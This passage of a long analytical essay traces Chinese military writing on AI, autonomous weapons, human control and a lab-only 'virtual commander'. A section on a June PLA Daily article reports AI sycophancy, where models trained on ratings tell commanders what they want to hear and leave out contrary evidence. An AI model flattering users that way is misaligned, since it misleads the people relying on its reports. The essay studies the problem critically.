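The supervisor also has to understand what the weapon is doing, which becomes harder as its instructions become more general. Li Shihua and his co-authors distinguished three kinds of intelligentized weapon. A "rule-based" weapon follows fixed rules, an "adaptive" one works from the commander's intention, and a "deliberative" one adjusts its own operations to fit an overall concept. A supervisor can check a rule-based weapon against its rules, but with a deliberative one he would have to decide whether an unexpected move was an error or a good idea he hadn't thought of.

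Officers may hesitate to overrule such a machine. Also in March 2022, CNA reports, three researchers from PLA Unit 61001 wrote that algorithms could give commanders of average intelligence the genius of history's greatest commanders. An average officer who believed this would need unusual confidence to cancel the machine's attack with three seconds to decide. He might still be blamed for the nine mistakes, because he formally had the power to prevent them.

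### Faster decisions from the top

If machines take over the individual shots, authority could move down or up the chain of command. A junior supervisor may gain independence because only he is close enough to intervene, or headquarters may use the same technology to run the battle directly.

In Mayer's reading, the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, the National Defence University's textbook, treats AI more as a way to speed up centralised decisions than to delegate them, though it acknowledges that operations need flexibility. It presents machine intelligence and cooperation between people and machines as ways to decide better and faster than an enemy. It also ties intelligentization to the Party's guidance of the armed forces. Mayer infers that senior leaders could use AI to monitor operations in detail and tighten the Party's control.

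The claim about centralised decisions would matter a lot if it is right, but Mayer supports it with an article by the scholar M. Taylor Fravel instead of a passage from the book. The claim fits the PLA's habits, such as live video from ships and orders that skip intermediate headquarters. It is also compatible with the trend that Yan and his colleagues described, because an army could let machines fire more freely while leaving fewer decisions to junior officers. Twenty remotely piloted drones need many operators, each of whom makes decisions and may misunderstand an order. Senior commanders could more easily watch one supervisor and a program.

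However, central control does not give anyone more time, because a general watching the same screen from a theatre command also has three seconds per target, minus the signal delay. He can usefully decide whether the swarm should attack, where and for how long. Mayer does not report anything in the textbook about who, if anyone, must approve each strike.

### An American directive without a Chinese counterpart

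The United States has a public rule on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as Kania quotes it. A weapon whose attacks a supervisor can veto but need not approve meets this definition, because it attacks if the supervisor does nothing. Under China's submissions to the UN, it would not count as an unacceptable autonomous weapon, because people can stop it.

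The American directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before their developers begin work and again before troops receive them, with exceptions that include some defences against sudden attack. A weapon like the twenty drones could pass, but the directive makes identifiable people responsible for deciding whether it should.

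In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese parallel. She found that Chinese researchers sometimes ranked systems by "levels of intelligence", but these rankings described what a weapon could do and did not set rules for its use. China's main public statements since then have not set such rules either. The position paper of 2021, the working paper of 2022 and the arms control white paper of November 2025 contain principles for states in general, but do not specify which PLA officer may let a weapon fire by itself or who can withdraw that permission. The Tsinghua glossary of 2024 defines how people might authorise an AI system to act within limits, but it is not binding on any unit. The Defence Ministry's call for human primacy in March 2026 was also general.

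The PLA may still have such a rule, since many of its regulations are secret. Xi must approve the development of major weapons, and his approval could serve the same purpose as the American review. A Party committee can also set limits for a swarm, as it does for a destroyer. Even if the PLA published a rule, it could ignore it in a war.

The officers writing for PLA Daily gave little sign that they were explaining an existing rule. Li Shihua and his co-authors listed unclear rules of engagement among the conditions future commanders would face. Zhao and Lü cited no Chinese regulation on which decisions a commander must confirm, and took their example from a foreign army.

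## 2024 to 2025: An AI commander confined to the laboratory

Zhao and Lü's commander led a group of drones from his own aircraft or vehicle. In 2024 a team at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang, Hebei province, made public a "virtual commander", software that commands all branches of the PLA at once, but only in computer war games. Chen's South China Morning Post story, *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, attributed this restriction to the rule that the Party commands the gun, though the team's own paper suggests a more ordinary reason.

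The paper is *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*, by Jia, Ming and Ge (2025), in the journal Command Control and Simulation. Chen calls the journal "Common Control & Simulation" and dates the paper to May 2024, but the printed issue is dated February 2025. The dates probably differ because journals often put articles online months before printing them.

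### A stand-in for scarce generals

The PLA tests its war plans in simulations. When a plan goes wrong in a simulation of a whole campaign, a commander has to respond, but senior commanders are few and rarely available. Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, which reproduces the newspaper's story almost word for word, quotes the team blaming poor experimental results on the lack of a joint-level commander.

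Suppose planners want to test a landing against five enemy responses in four kinds of weather, and to repeat each combination fifty times because luck affects the outcome. They would need to run 1,000 war games. A general who played one a day would need almost three years, and long before the end he would know the scenario too well to react naturally.

Jia and colleagues call their solution "man-not-in-loop" simulation, meaning that nobody intervenes while the simulation runs. People still set it up and study the results, and no real weapon fires, so the phrase is less alarming here than in the debate about weapons.

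The software combines a model of the commander's thinking, a model of his behaviour and a model that connects both to the war game. The team based it on the theory of natural decision-making, which holds that experienced people under pressure recognise a situation similar to one they have met before and take the first plan that seems good enough, rather than comparing every option. The virtual commander likewise searches its stored cases for a similar situation and quickly works out a usable plan. If the battle goes badly, it looks for new threats and plans again. It learns from victories and defeats.

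The team also gave it human weaknesses. Its store of knowledge has a size limit, and the software discards some of the contents when it is full. Its "personality" is a group of settings that the team can adjust, initially set to imitate a calm, experienced strategist who does not act on impulse. To show how much real commanders differ, Chen contrasts Peng Dehuai, who took risks against American forces in Korea, with the more cautious Lin Biao. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* turned this into a claim that the software imitates the styles of different generals, which goes further than the original story.

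Forgetfulness is useful in a test because an army led by people needs plans that work even when the commander forgets something. But it also means that the team was building a realistic substitute for a general rather than the best possible one.

The virtual commander's weak point is the experience it can draw on. China has not fought a war since its 1979 conflict with Vietnam, and CNAS (2019) found intense concern there about "peace disease". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cited in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026), says PLA leaders particularly value AI decision-making because most of their people have never been in battle. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) similarly describes AI war games as China's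 substitute for combat experience. But the virtual commander decides by recalling similar cases, and if most of those cases come from other simulations, it will mainly learn how the designers of those simulations imagine war.

### The newspaper's reason and the paper's

Chen begins the story by stating that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces, then cites "the Party commands the gun" and explains that only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. This explanation is the newspaper's own. The Party is not mentioned in the paper's abstract or in the passages Chen quotes. EurAsian Times attributes the principle to the paper, but it also repeats Chen's wrong name for the journal, so it was probably paraphrasing Chen's story.

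The newspaper has read too much into a PLA paper before. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined a story claiming that military researchers had experimented on commercial Chinese chatbots. The researchers had typed in questions and recorded the answers, as any customer could.

The team built the software to test plans, so it belongs in war games. The word "cage" in Chen's headline suggests instead that it is too dangerous to release. The software would probably need considerable redesign to work in a real headquarters, because real reports arrive late and contradict one another.

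The rule also does not obviously prohibit an AI commander. If only the commission may mobilise the PLA, a human general may not do so on his own authority either. The rule determines who can send the army to war, but leaves open whether the commission could then let a machine direct part of the fighting on its behalf. Chen names no regulation against this, though a secret one may exist.

One of the story's quotations bears on Party control, although Chen does not comment on it. Jia's team describes the highest-level commander as the "sole core decision-making entity" for the operation. A real PLA campaign also has a Party committee and a political commissar. The team may have left them out because simulating even one commander's thinking is difficult. But a war game without a committee omits its delays and disagreements, so the simulated PLA may react faster than the real one would.

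### What officers thought AI could not do

In April 2024 the US Naval War College published a translation of *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), an article from People's Navy, the Chinese navy's newspaper. Zhang argues against both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do anything. The article belongs to the newspaper's series on Xi's 2022 call for unmanned forces.

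Zhang expected AI to change the form of war thoroughly. Mixed formations of people and machines, and swarms of unmanned weapons, would become the main way of fighting. Some weapon systems would have a weak centre or none, and this would "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". But AI could not change the essence of war, which Zhang defined as "the politics of bloodshed". Soldiers and ordinary people would still determine the outcome, and some wars would still require the courage to fight against the odds.

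These claims are compatible because they are about different people. Whole armies and populations determine the outcome, while the model that AI will overturn involves individual commanders. A swarm that nobody directs would therefore be consistent with Zhang's argument, as it would have been with Ma Rongsheng's in 2019. Zhang adds that war must always serve politics, which leaves its aims to political leaders. In China that means the Party, though Clausewitz held the same view of war and politics in Prussia.

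Another article in the series, Zhao and Su's "Dominating the Battlefield", was less cautious. The college's China Maritime Studies Institute published translations of both articles, and its announcement describes Zhao and Su's as praising unmanned systems for "eliminating the need for command and control". Zhao and Su presumably meant eliminating constant remote control, since few navies would want weapons that nobody commands.

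PLA Daily returned to the subject on 31 December 2024. Some later web summaries misdate the article, but The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), published four days later, confirms that it appeared on New Year's Eve. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, a reprint from the South China Morning Post, reports three main arguments for keeping the final decision with human commanders:

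- **Accountability:** AI cannot reflect on its own actions or take responsibility for them.
- **Creativity:** AI works within limits set by its algorithms and is often unoriginal, while a human can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses.
- **Opaque reasoning:** AI is a "black box", so a human has to guard against its errors.

AlphaGo had already weakened the argument from creativity by 2019. Opaque reasoning is a real problem, but requiring a human decision solves only part of it. Suppose a system recommends shelling a farmhouse and cannot explain why. An officer with his own view of the farmhouse can check for a gun in the yard, but an officer who has only the recommendation must either trust it or refuse. The army gains nothing from the system if he always refuses, and his approval adds little if he always agrees. The argument from opacity is therefore an argument for giving officers independent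 information.

Accountability remains the strongest of the three. A 2025 PLA Daily article, cited in War on the Rocks, likewise argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

The December article also favoured two arrangements. In one, "humans plan and AI executes", with some human oversight. In the other, machines analyse data and suggest actions, and commanders make the final decisions. A drone that picks its own target within a human plan could satisfy the first arrangement but not the second.

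According to The Star, the article claimed that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for final decisions. Yuan Yi and his colleagues had proposed in 2019 that AI be given command authority in missile defence. The claim is also doubtful for ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, unless switching the gun on counts as the final decision. The Star reports no argument in the article based on Party control.

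### Doubts in the journals, ambitions in the newspaper

Two outside studies give a broader picture than a few articles can. For CSET's 2024 report, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Of those 59, PLA researchers wrote 20, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at non-PLA universities wrote 12. Because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that China was weak in it. This is sensible, though people sometimes recommend improving things that already work.

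Many authors did not trust existing AI. They thought it could not make value judgments or tell fighters from civilians, and that officers might not believe recommendations nobody could explain. Bresnick's table of concerns gives eight examples about explaining AI's results and two about controlling it. These examples don't cover all 59 articles, but they suggest that specialists may have worried more about not understanding AI than about losing control of it.

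Chinese military writers also worried about data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others noted that China had no recent combat data and that its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of war. Some doubted that data could ever give an AI weapon combat experience, although the military hopes AI will make up for its own lack of experience. Proposed remedies included simulated data and methods that learn from small samples. Despite these concerns, the writers generally favoured developing the weapons.

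*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examined a more public source, all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found that 132 of them referred to intelligentization. Forty discussed AI in military decision-making and 27 discussed unmanned weapons, so the newspaper's theorists were at least as interested in using AI for command as in drones.

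Some of them expected AI to take over that job in three phases:

1. AI improves human decisions, for example by finding past wars that resemble the present one.
2. AI writes the reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually the whole operational plan, following the commander's guidance.
3. AI takes part in everything from planning to combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

They argued that the last phase was likely because AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and might surpass most commanders too. But an exam is a poor model of war, since it has a complete set of questions and no enemy trying to make the candidate fail. Their opponents were also guessing when they expected humans to remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield until the "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, which assumes that point is far away.

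Takagi found that the newspaper's writers understood the dangers well. They discussed biased data, weapons that act against their operators' intentions, and crises that move faster than political leaders can decide. The last comes closest to a worry about political control, but it applies to any government. Some writers wanted a human in the loop because AI has no morality or empathy and might kill innocent people.

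They backed AI anyway because they hoped to design a new form of war and make the enemy react to it. Takagi leaves the question in the title open. Air power theorists of the 1920s wrongly expected bombing alone to win wars, but Germany's new theory of armoured warfare helped it defeat France in 1940.

The contrast between sceptical engineers and enthusiastic newspaper theorists may partly reflect which articles were collected and when they were written. Bresnick chose articles about obstacles, and his collection ends in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT appeared, while Takagi's writers had a whole year to be impressed by it. Doubts also remained despite the enthusiasm. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) find that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that integrating AI will be difficult and may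 create weaknesses an enemy can exploit.

### A strike system that waits for the order to fire

The equipment on sale was more advanced than some of the writing suggests. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the Chinese arms maker Norinco presented its Intelligent Precision Strike System. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* reports that in a recent PLA exercise the system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, distributed firing information and made follow-up strikes. A video at Norinco's booth presented almost all of this as autonomous, but not giving the commands to fire.

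Judging by its sales video, Norinco thought buyers wanted a human to give the order. The video is only weak evidence of how well the system works or how a unit would use it in a war.

How much control that order gives an officer depends on what it covers. He might have to approve each shot, or he might approve a strike plan with thirty targets. In the second case, one command authorises thirty attacks, though he may have examined only three closely. If the first shell misses a launcher and the launcher drives off towards a village, someone also has to decide whether the original order still applies to a follow-up strike. The video's formula, as Defense One reports it, does not settle this.

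### Are the limits stricter at headquarters?

In Chen's account, drones and robotic dogs at the front receive more freedom to move and the power to fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. Yuan and his colleagues proposed a similar division in 2019, with AI gaining authority over tactics and humans keeping control of strategy. The clearest public commitment to human control came in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star.

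The line is less clear in practice. Norinco's system works at the front but leaves the order to fire to a human. The December article called for commanders to make the final decision and gave missile defence, one of the most urgent tasks in war, as an example. Chen cites no rule that gives drones the authority to fire, so he may be describing a trend or only an expectation.

Any army has good reasons to be stricter about human control at higher levels of command, where there is usually more time to decide and mistakes do more damage. The state of the technology also helps explain the difference. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that AI is already observable in unmanned systems, while PLA researchers expect AI-enabled battlefield command only in the distant future. Some of the human authority at headquarters may therefore survive because nothing can replace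 it yet, and the PLA's commitment to it will not really be tested until a machine can do a general's job.

Meanwhile, the PLA is seeking AI for use in its headquarters. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to trace the military's ambitions for AI in command, intelligence, targeting and related work. Defense One describes Tianji, a product of the Chinese company U-Tenet, as a cloud-based "decision-making brain" for operational planning.

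Such tools may influence a war more than an armed drone does, even if they never give an order. A general who chooses among three plans keeps the authority to decide, but the software may have discarded a better fourth plan before he saw it. A drone that misidentifies a bus may kill everyone on board, but a flawed plan may send thousands of soldiers to the wrong beach, even with a human approving it at every level.

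By 2026 China was testing an AI system meant to assist commanders under pressure. In simulated landings it made decisions 43 percent faster than experienced officers, according to The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*. The 90 percent accuracy in the title refers to identifying relevant information, which is only part of a commander's job.

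## 2026: New warnings as Xi orders faster adoption

In 2026 Chinese officials warned other countries about AI in war, while the PLA's own press urged officers to adopt it faster. On 11 March a journalist asked Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, about reports that the Pentagon wanted American technology companies to let it use their AI without restriction, and that US forces had used AI heavily against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that giving algorithms power over life and death would weaken ethical restraint and responsibility in war, and could end in "technological runaway", the ministry's English phrase for loss of control. He added that the catastrophe in *The Terminator*, a film in which machines turn on humanity, might become real.

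The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English. In both versions, humans must have the leading role in military AI, but only the English adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". China had made the same promise in Chinese in its April 2025 submission to the UN, so the translator probably added a familiar line rather than a promise meant only for foreigners.

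Jiang also objected to AI "excessively" affecting decisions about war. This wording allows some influence without specifying how much, which is convenient for a ministry whose army wants software to plan operations.

### Two lessons from the Iran war

Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted that PLA writers were commenting more on US wartime use of AI. On 23 April, six weeks after Jiang's answer, PLA Daily drew a much more favourable lesson from the Iran war. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper's commentary described the war as the first in which AI had been used throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing results. The commentary called this a practical demonstration of AI's value and urged the PLA to speed up.

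The commentary called for AI that predicts an enemy's intentions, writes several battle plans and compares them quantitatively, and responds to sudden threats within seconds. It also called for swarms, and for munitions that find their own way to a target despite electronic interference. It kept the principle of a "human-in-the-loop" for crewed and uncrewed forces fighting together.

The last two goals are hard to combine because an operator whose link is jammed cannot approve a new target. If approval before launch is enough, the human is in the loop only until then. Liu reports nothing in the commentary that specifies whether it is enough.

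Jiang and the newspaper did not quite contradict each other. He condemned unrestricted use of AI and its use against other countries' sovereignty, while the newspaper focused on how well it had worked. But if the Chinese government seriously expected such wars to end like *The Terminator*, it would presumably give its army a stronger warning than one phrase about the human role in the loop.

### Meng Xiangqing in Singapore

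Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the National Defence University, led the PLA's delegation of experts and scholars to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, and spoke there on 30 May. *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展* (Guo Yuandan and Su Yaxuan, 2026) reports that he wanted humans to hold final decision authority over weapons and keep control of war itself. He also warned of a "rules vacuum" in military technology. He repeated Jiang's lines about algorithms, life and death, and *The Terminator*, so the two were probably using the same talking points.

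Meng said that China opposed both developing and using lethal intelligent weapons that humans cannot control. His wording is broader than China's position in 2018, when its diplomats wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it probably doesn't mean a new policy. He pointed to the position paper China had already submitted and repeated its support for a binding treaty when conditions are ripe. His wording also concerns whether humans are *able* to control a weapon, so a drone with a working recall button would be acceptable here too.

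More unusually, he gave the use of large AI models in wartime decisions as an example of a dangerous trend. Such models may only advise the people who fire weapons. Ten days later, PLA Daily explained how that advice could go wrong.

### An adviser that agrees

The newspaper's 9 June article was about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear, even when this means endorsing obvious errors. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* quotes passages that describe sycophancy as a "severe threat", far more dangerous in military use than in daily life.

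The article traced the problem to the way developers train models and to feedback from users. In a common method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. People tend to like being told they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them without anyone programming it to flatter.

Suppose a commander favours landing on a northern beach because he believes the enemy has left it weakly defended. He asks an intelligence tool to confirm this, and it highlights satellite pictures of empty trenches but leaves out radio traffic that suggests reserves nearby. A planning tool then uses the weak defence as a premise and offers three plans, all for the northern beach. He tests the best plan in a computer war game built on the same premise, and the landing succeeds. He thinks he has three independent confirmations, but all of them come from his own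 initial belief.

An example with invented numbers shows the damage to his judgment. He starts out 60 percent sure that he is right, or odds of 3 to 2. If an honest adviser who is right four times in five agrees with him, the odds should rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or four, to 6 to 1, making him 86 percent sure. A flatterer agrees whether he is right or wrong, so its agreement should leave him at 60 percent. If he mistakes three flattering tools for three honest and independent advisers, he multiplies the odds by four three times, reaches 96 to 1, and attacks because he is 99 percent sure that he is right.

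PLA Daily's article said the military is rapidly adopting generative AI for these same uses (command, intelligence assessment and war games). It warned that flattery could create "information cocoons" around users and lead to miscalculation, losses and harm to bystanders.

This danger is more awkward for PLA writers than a drone that mistakes a bus for a launcher, because keeping a human in charge does nothing to prevent it. The commander in the example has plenty of time and makes every decision himself. His final decision was supposed to catch the machine's errors, but here the machine is repeating his own mistake. A Party committee reviewing the plan might catch it if its members question the intelligence themselves and don't all read the same summary.

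The June article called for action to protect PLA operations. In April 2025, the newspaper had warned that commanders could come to depend on the technology and amplify bias in its training data, and it had offered a more practical answer. According to Defense One (2025), it proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games with humans and machines, so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Later commentators wanted instructors to see when and why an officer overrides a wrong algorithm.

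Such training should work better against ordinary errors than against flattery, because an officer has more reason to question advice that contradicts what he sees than advice that supports his plan. Instructors would have to give him credit for rejecting a recommendation he liked. As a simple check, a second officer could ask the tool to confirm that the *southern* beach is the weaker one. If it agrees with both officers, neither answer is very reliable.

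Researchers outside China share the worry. A year earlier, Kwik (2025) had examined flattery in military targeting and planning tools in *Digital Yes-Men*, while at a research institute in the Netherlands, where the army is developing its own version of ChatGPT. The Asser Institute's summary of that work, *Digital yes-men*, describes the proposed remedy as better design combined with more training. Design probably matters more, since a model that has learned to agree will keep agreeing however well its users are trained.

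### Xi's call and the journals' proposals

The warnings did not slow the push for more AI. On 14 July, PLA Daily called for a leap in intelligentized command and control. On 30 July, shortly before the PLA's 99th anniversary, Xi spoke at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. He told the PLA to "strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to the state news agency's account quoted in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026).

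Xi's brief remarks have far more authority than any article in PLA Daily. An officer could take Jiang's answer in March as a message to Washington, but Xi's remarks were about work that the officer's own unit would have to do. In Varma's account, Xi did not discuss who should decide to open fire.

Xi did say that the result should be judged by combat capability, and he asked for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions. This could count for or against human control, depending largely on what the PLA's testers choose to simulate. Testers who measure only speed will mark down a weapon that waits for approval, while those who include jamming, decoys and civilian traffic may find that a human in the loop prevents serious mistakes.

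In August two articles in China Military Science, a leading defence journal, proposed more detailed uses for AI. One was by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Zhu wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data and display the situation in real time. Algorithms would produce the best plans, and AI would automate decisions, also in real time. Zhu also expected advanced combat capability to centre on the contest over how people perceive and think, and wanted the PLA to use AI to outpace an enemy in psychological warfare.

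The phrase "automate decisions", the boldest in these reports, is weak evidence that Zhu wants machines to open fire by themselves. InternetUA's text appears to be a translation of Bloomberg's English report about a Chinese article. The original phrase may mean that software makes the decision, or only that it quickly prepares one for an officer. Even if software makes the decision, the phrase might apply to matters such as which radar should follow which aircraft.

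In the second article, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defence Technology called for people and machines to make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans. This is close to what PLA writers had proposed in 2019, and it is more cautious than Zhu's plan if he meant automation literally.

Zhu counted self-reliance in new technology as an advantage for the PLA. But according to the same report, at least seven university laboratories supporting the armed forces had tried to obtain advanced chips from the American company Nvidia.

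By then the newspaper's website was also discussing how to build military AI agents, programs that can carry out a multi-step task without instructions for each step. Jaehwan Lim, a scholar of China's army, doubted that PLA Daily could keep its old promise that AI would not replace commanders (Lim 2026, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*).

### Against the will of the commander

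In September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented the views of an American and a Chinese author on what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Its readers were mainly foreign policy specialists. Jiang and Meng had taken the same theme of human control abroad.

PLA Daily's articles that autumn were mostly about other subjects. "Military rules before algorithms", republished on 1 October, opens with how to make AI useful in battle, although its title suggests a call to restrain it. It argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by themselves, and that armies also needed suitable organisation, tactics and command.

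An article republished on 24 October began by quoting Engels, who wrote that once armies apply a technical advance, it almost forcibly changes how they fight, often against the commander's will. Ma Rongsheng had quoted Engels in the same newspaper in 2019 for nearly the opposite purpose, to show that people, not guns, win battles. The two quotations are compatible, because the first is about generals having to give up familiar tactics, and a weapon can make a tactic obsolete while staying under human control. But the newspaper had gone from quoting Engels to reassure commanders to quoting him to hurry them.

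In early November another writer took up Mao's phrase about learning war through war. The article described a combat system that organises and updates itself during the fighting, learning from experience, repairing its weaknesses and expanding its own functions. In Geneva, China had listed autonomous learning and expansion beyond human expectations among the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The two descriptions are strikingly similar but not equivalent, because a combat system in PLA usage includes people and whole units as well as machines. Its commanders may also anticipate everything it learns, though they would still need a way to find out what it had learned.

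A third article, republished on 5 November, was more cautious. Its author wrote that AI had made the battlefield more transparent but had hidden the uncertainty of command in every link of the chain rather than removing it. The flattered commander, for example, sees three confident assessments but cannot see that they share one unsupported assumption.

On 24 November Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng gave a fuller account of how commanders would think in such a war. They wrote that people would make qualitative judgments, concentrating on strategy, creative thinking and weighing values, while machines did the calculation. Algorithms would find links in the data that no human could notice, such as a particular enemy commander's habits in his radio traffic. Since the best plan may change by the minute, the commander would stop looking for it and choose a good enough one from a list with estimated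 chances and drawbacks.

They also wanted software to clean the information before the commander sees it. It would assess how reliable and recent each item is, remove the noise, and give him a ranked selection instead of the raw data. Officers who have too much to read need something like this, but the commander won't know to ask for what the software removes. In the example of the northern beach, it might remove the radio traffic about enemy reserves as noise, even without any flattery.

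Their most ambitious idea is a network of soldiers, drones, scouts and command centres in which each member would observe and judge threats without waiting for instructions. If an enemy knocked out a command post, the rest could share information and keep a basic cycle of perception and judgment going. An enemy would probably attack command posts early, so the PLA has good reason to prepare for this. The passage does not say who could then order an attack. The PLA's emergency rule covers an officer who has lost contact, but the network also includes drones.

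Zhang Xicheng was more impatient the next day. He compared preparing for intelligentized war to a quiz question that the PLA must answer, and answer before its rivals do. He wrote that failing to respond is itself the greatest risk. He complained of units that receive new equipment but keep commanding by old habits, and of advanced machines that remain "technological ornaments" because their data does not connect. He did want realistic training to test the technology against an opponent. But he used the fear of falling behind as a reason to hurry, and Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei had warned in the same newspaper in 2020 that this fear would make states adopt AI they could not rely on.

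### What each audience heard

The main statements on military AI differed in vocabulary according to their audience.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker or text | Audience | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Jiang Bin | Foreigners | Human primacy and control |
| 23 April | PLA Daily on the Iran war | PLA | Faster adoption, with a human in the loop |
| 30 May | Meng Xiangqing | Foreigners | Human control and decision authority |
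| 9 June | PLA Daily on flattery | PLA | Commanders' judgment |
| 30 July | Xi Jinping | Party leaders and the PLA | Combat capability |
| August | China Military Science | PLA | Faster decisions, help for commanders |
| 24 October | PLA Daily, quoting Engels | PLA | Technology changing how armies fight |
| 24 November | Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng | PLA | Commanders' thinking |
| 25 November | Zhang Xicheng | PLA | Competition and training |

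Speakers discussed human control mostly with foreigners, while writers addressing the PLA discussed how commanders could decide faster and better. The clearest exception is the April commentary, which told the PLA itself to keep a human in the loop. The difference need not be hypocrisy, since diplomats are asked which weapons states should allow and officers are asked how to win. But the PLA's engineers will probably design for the officers, and Zhang Xicheng writes at length about speed without saying who may stop the weapon.

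Neither Jiang nor Zhang Xicheng mentions the Party's command of the army, though one defends human authority and the other urges the PLA to give algorithms a larger role in its work.

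## 2026: Does Party control explain the insistence on human command?

Few of the Chinese texts on human control mention the Party's command of the army, which is a problem for the most obvious explanation of why they insist on human control. Kania gave that explanation in 2020, arguing that China's leaders have historically prized centralised control of the army and so may be reluctant to hand control to individual people, "let alone machines", for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command".

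Kania was speculating, and her note cites only the 2018 Study Times article on the "political attributes" of military AI. She also gave a more ordinary reason, which was that the Chinese military seemed to consider human involvement technically necessary for now, and might change its mind if waiting for a human became a liability in combat. Xi Jinping was the only person she was nearly certain would stay in the loop, for strategic decisions such as using nuclear weapons.

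Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) described much the same distrust but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Their Foreign Affairs article, *China's AI Arsenal*, draws on thousands of PLA procurement requests. They wrote that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. Software that anticipates an enemy's movements could help, they argued, and the PLA may be tempted to use it in place of its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". They warned that relying on it too heavily could lead to misread signals and bad military decisions.

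A leader's distrust of his subordinates could equally explain why he refuses to use machines or why he buys them. Distrust explains little without an account of when he would trust a machine more than an officer.

### Delegating to an officer or to a machine

Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A ruler (the principal) needs an agent to do what he can't do himself, but the agent may know things the ruler doesn't and may want something different. The ruler can check the agent beforehand, overrule him while he acts, or punish him afterwards. Officers and machines differ in all these respects.

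| What the ruler can do | Officer | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Check | Study his career and ask his colleagues, though he can hide his intentions | Repeat a test thousands of times, though an enemy may do something the test left out |
| Punish | Dismiss or imprison him, and the threat affects him in advance | Punish only the people who built, approved or launched it |
| Countermand | Order him to stop, though he may refuse or claim he never got the order | Order it to stop, if the link and the software work |

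A ruler who mainly fears a coup may find drones attractive, because they have no ambitions, cannot be bribed and have no old comrades to protect. If he mainly fears an accidental war, he may prefer an officer, who can notice that something is odd and knows he will be punished for ignoring it.

NBR describes both attitudes. It suggests that if corruption continues among senior officers, the PLA's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. But it also lists political risk among the obstacles to building such a system.

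A ruler who relies on machines must still trust people, however, because someone has to write the software, load the targets and hold the launch codes. Suppose a general plans to seize a city with 1,000 soldiers. Any of them may refuse to go or report him to a commissar. If a drone swarm could do the same job with twenty operators, he would have to win over only those twenty, so the Party would have fewer people to watch, but each would be more dangerous.

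Mao's concern about who held the gun implies that his successors should worry about who can launch a drone swarm. Requiring a human to approve each strike would not help if that human were a disloyal general. The Party would do better to divide the launch codes between a commander and a commissar, or to keep some of them in Beijing.

In a 2025 article in the *Journal of East Asia Security*, Mayer suggests that the Party could also control what the machines recommend. Because the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* ties intelligentization to the Party's guidance, Mayer infers that military AI will have to be politically reliable. Developers might filter its training data, limit how it operates or censor its output. In a war, its recommendations might serve the regime's security as well as military efficiency.

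Such filters would keep the advice from embarrassing the Party, but they could also make the advice worse. If developers removed every text suggesting that Taiwan's people would resist an invasion, a planning tool might recommend landing too few troops. Mayer infers all this from a general statement of doctrine, and there is little evidence that anyone has built such filters into a Chinese military system. Still, ideology could constrain military AI in this way without requiring any human to approve its decisions.

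### What Jaehwan Lim counted

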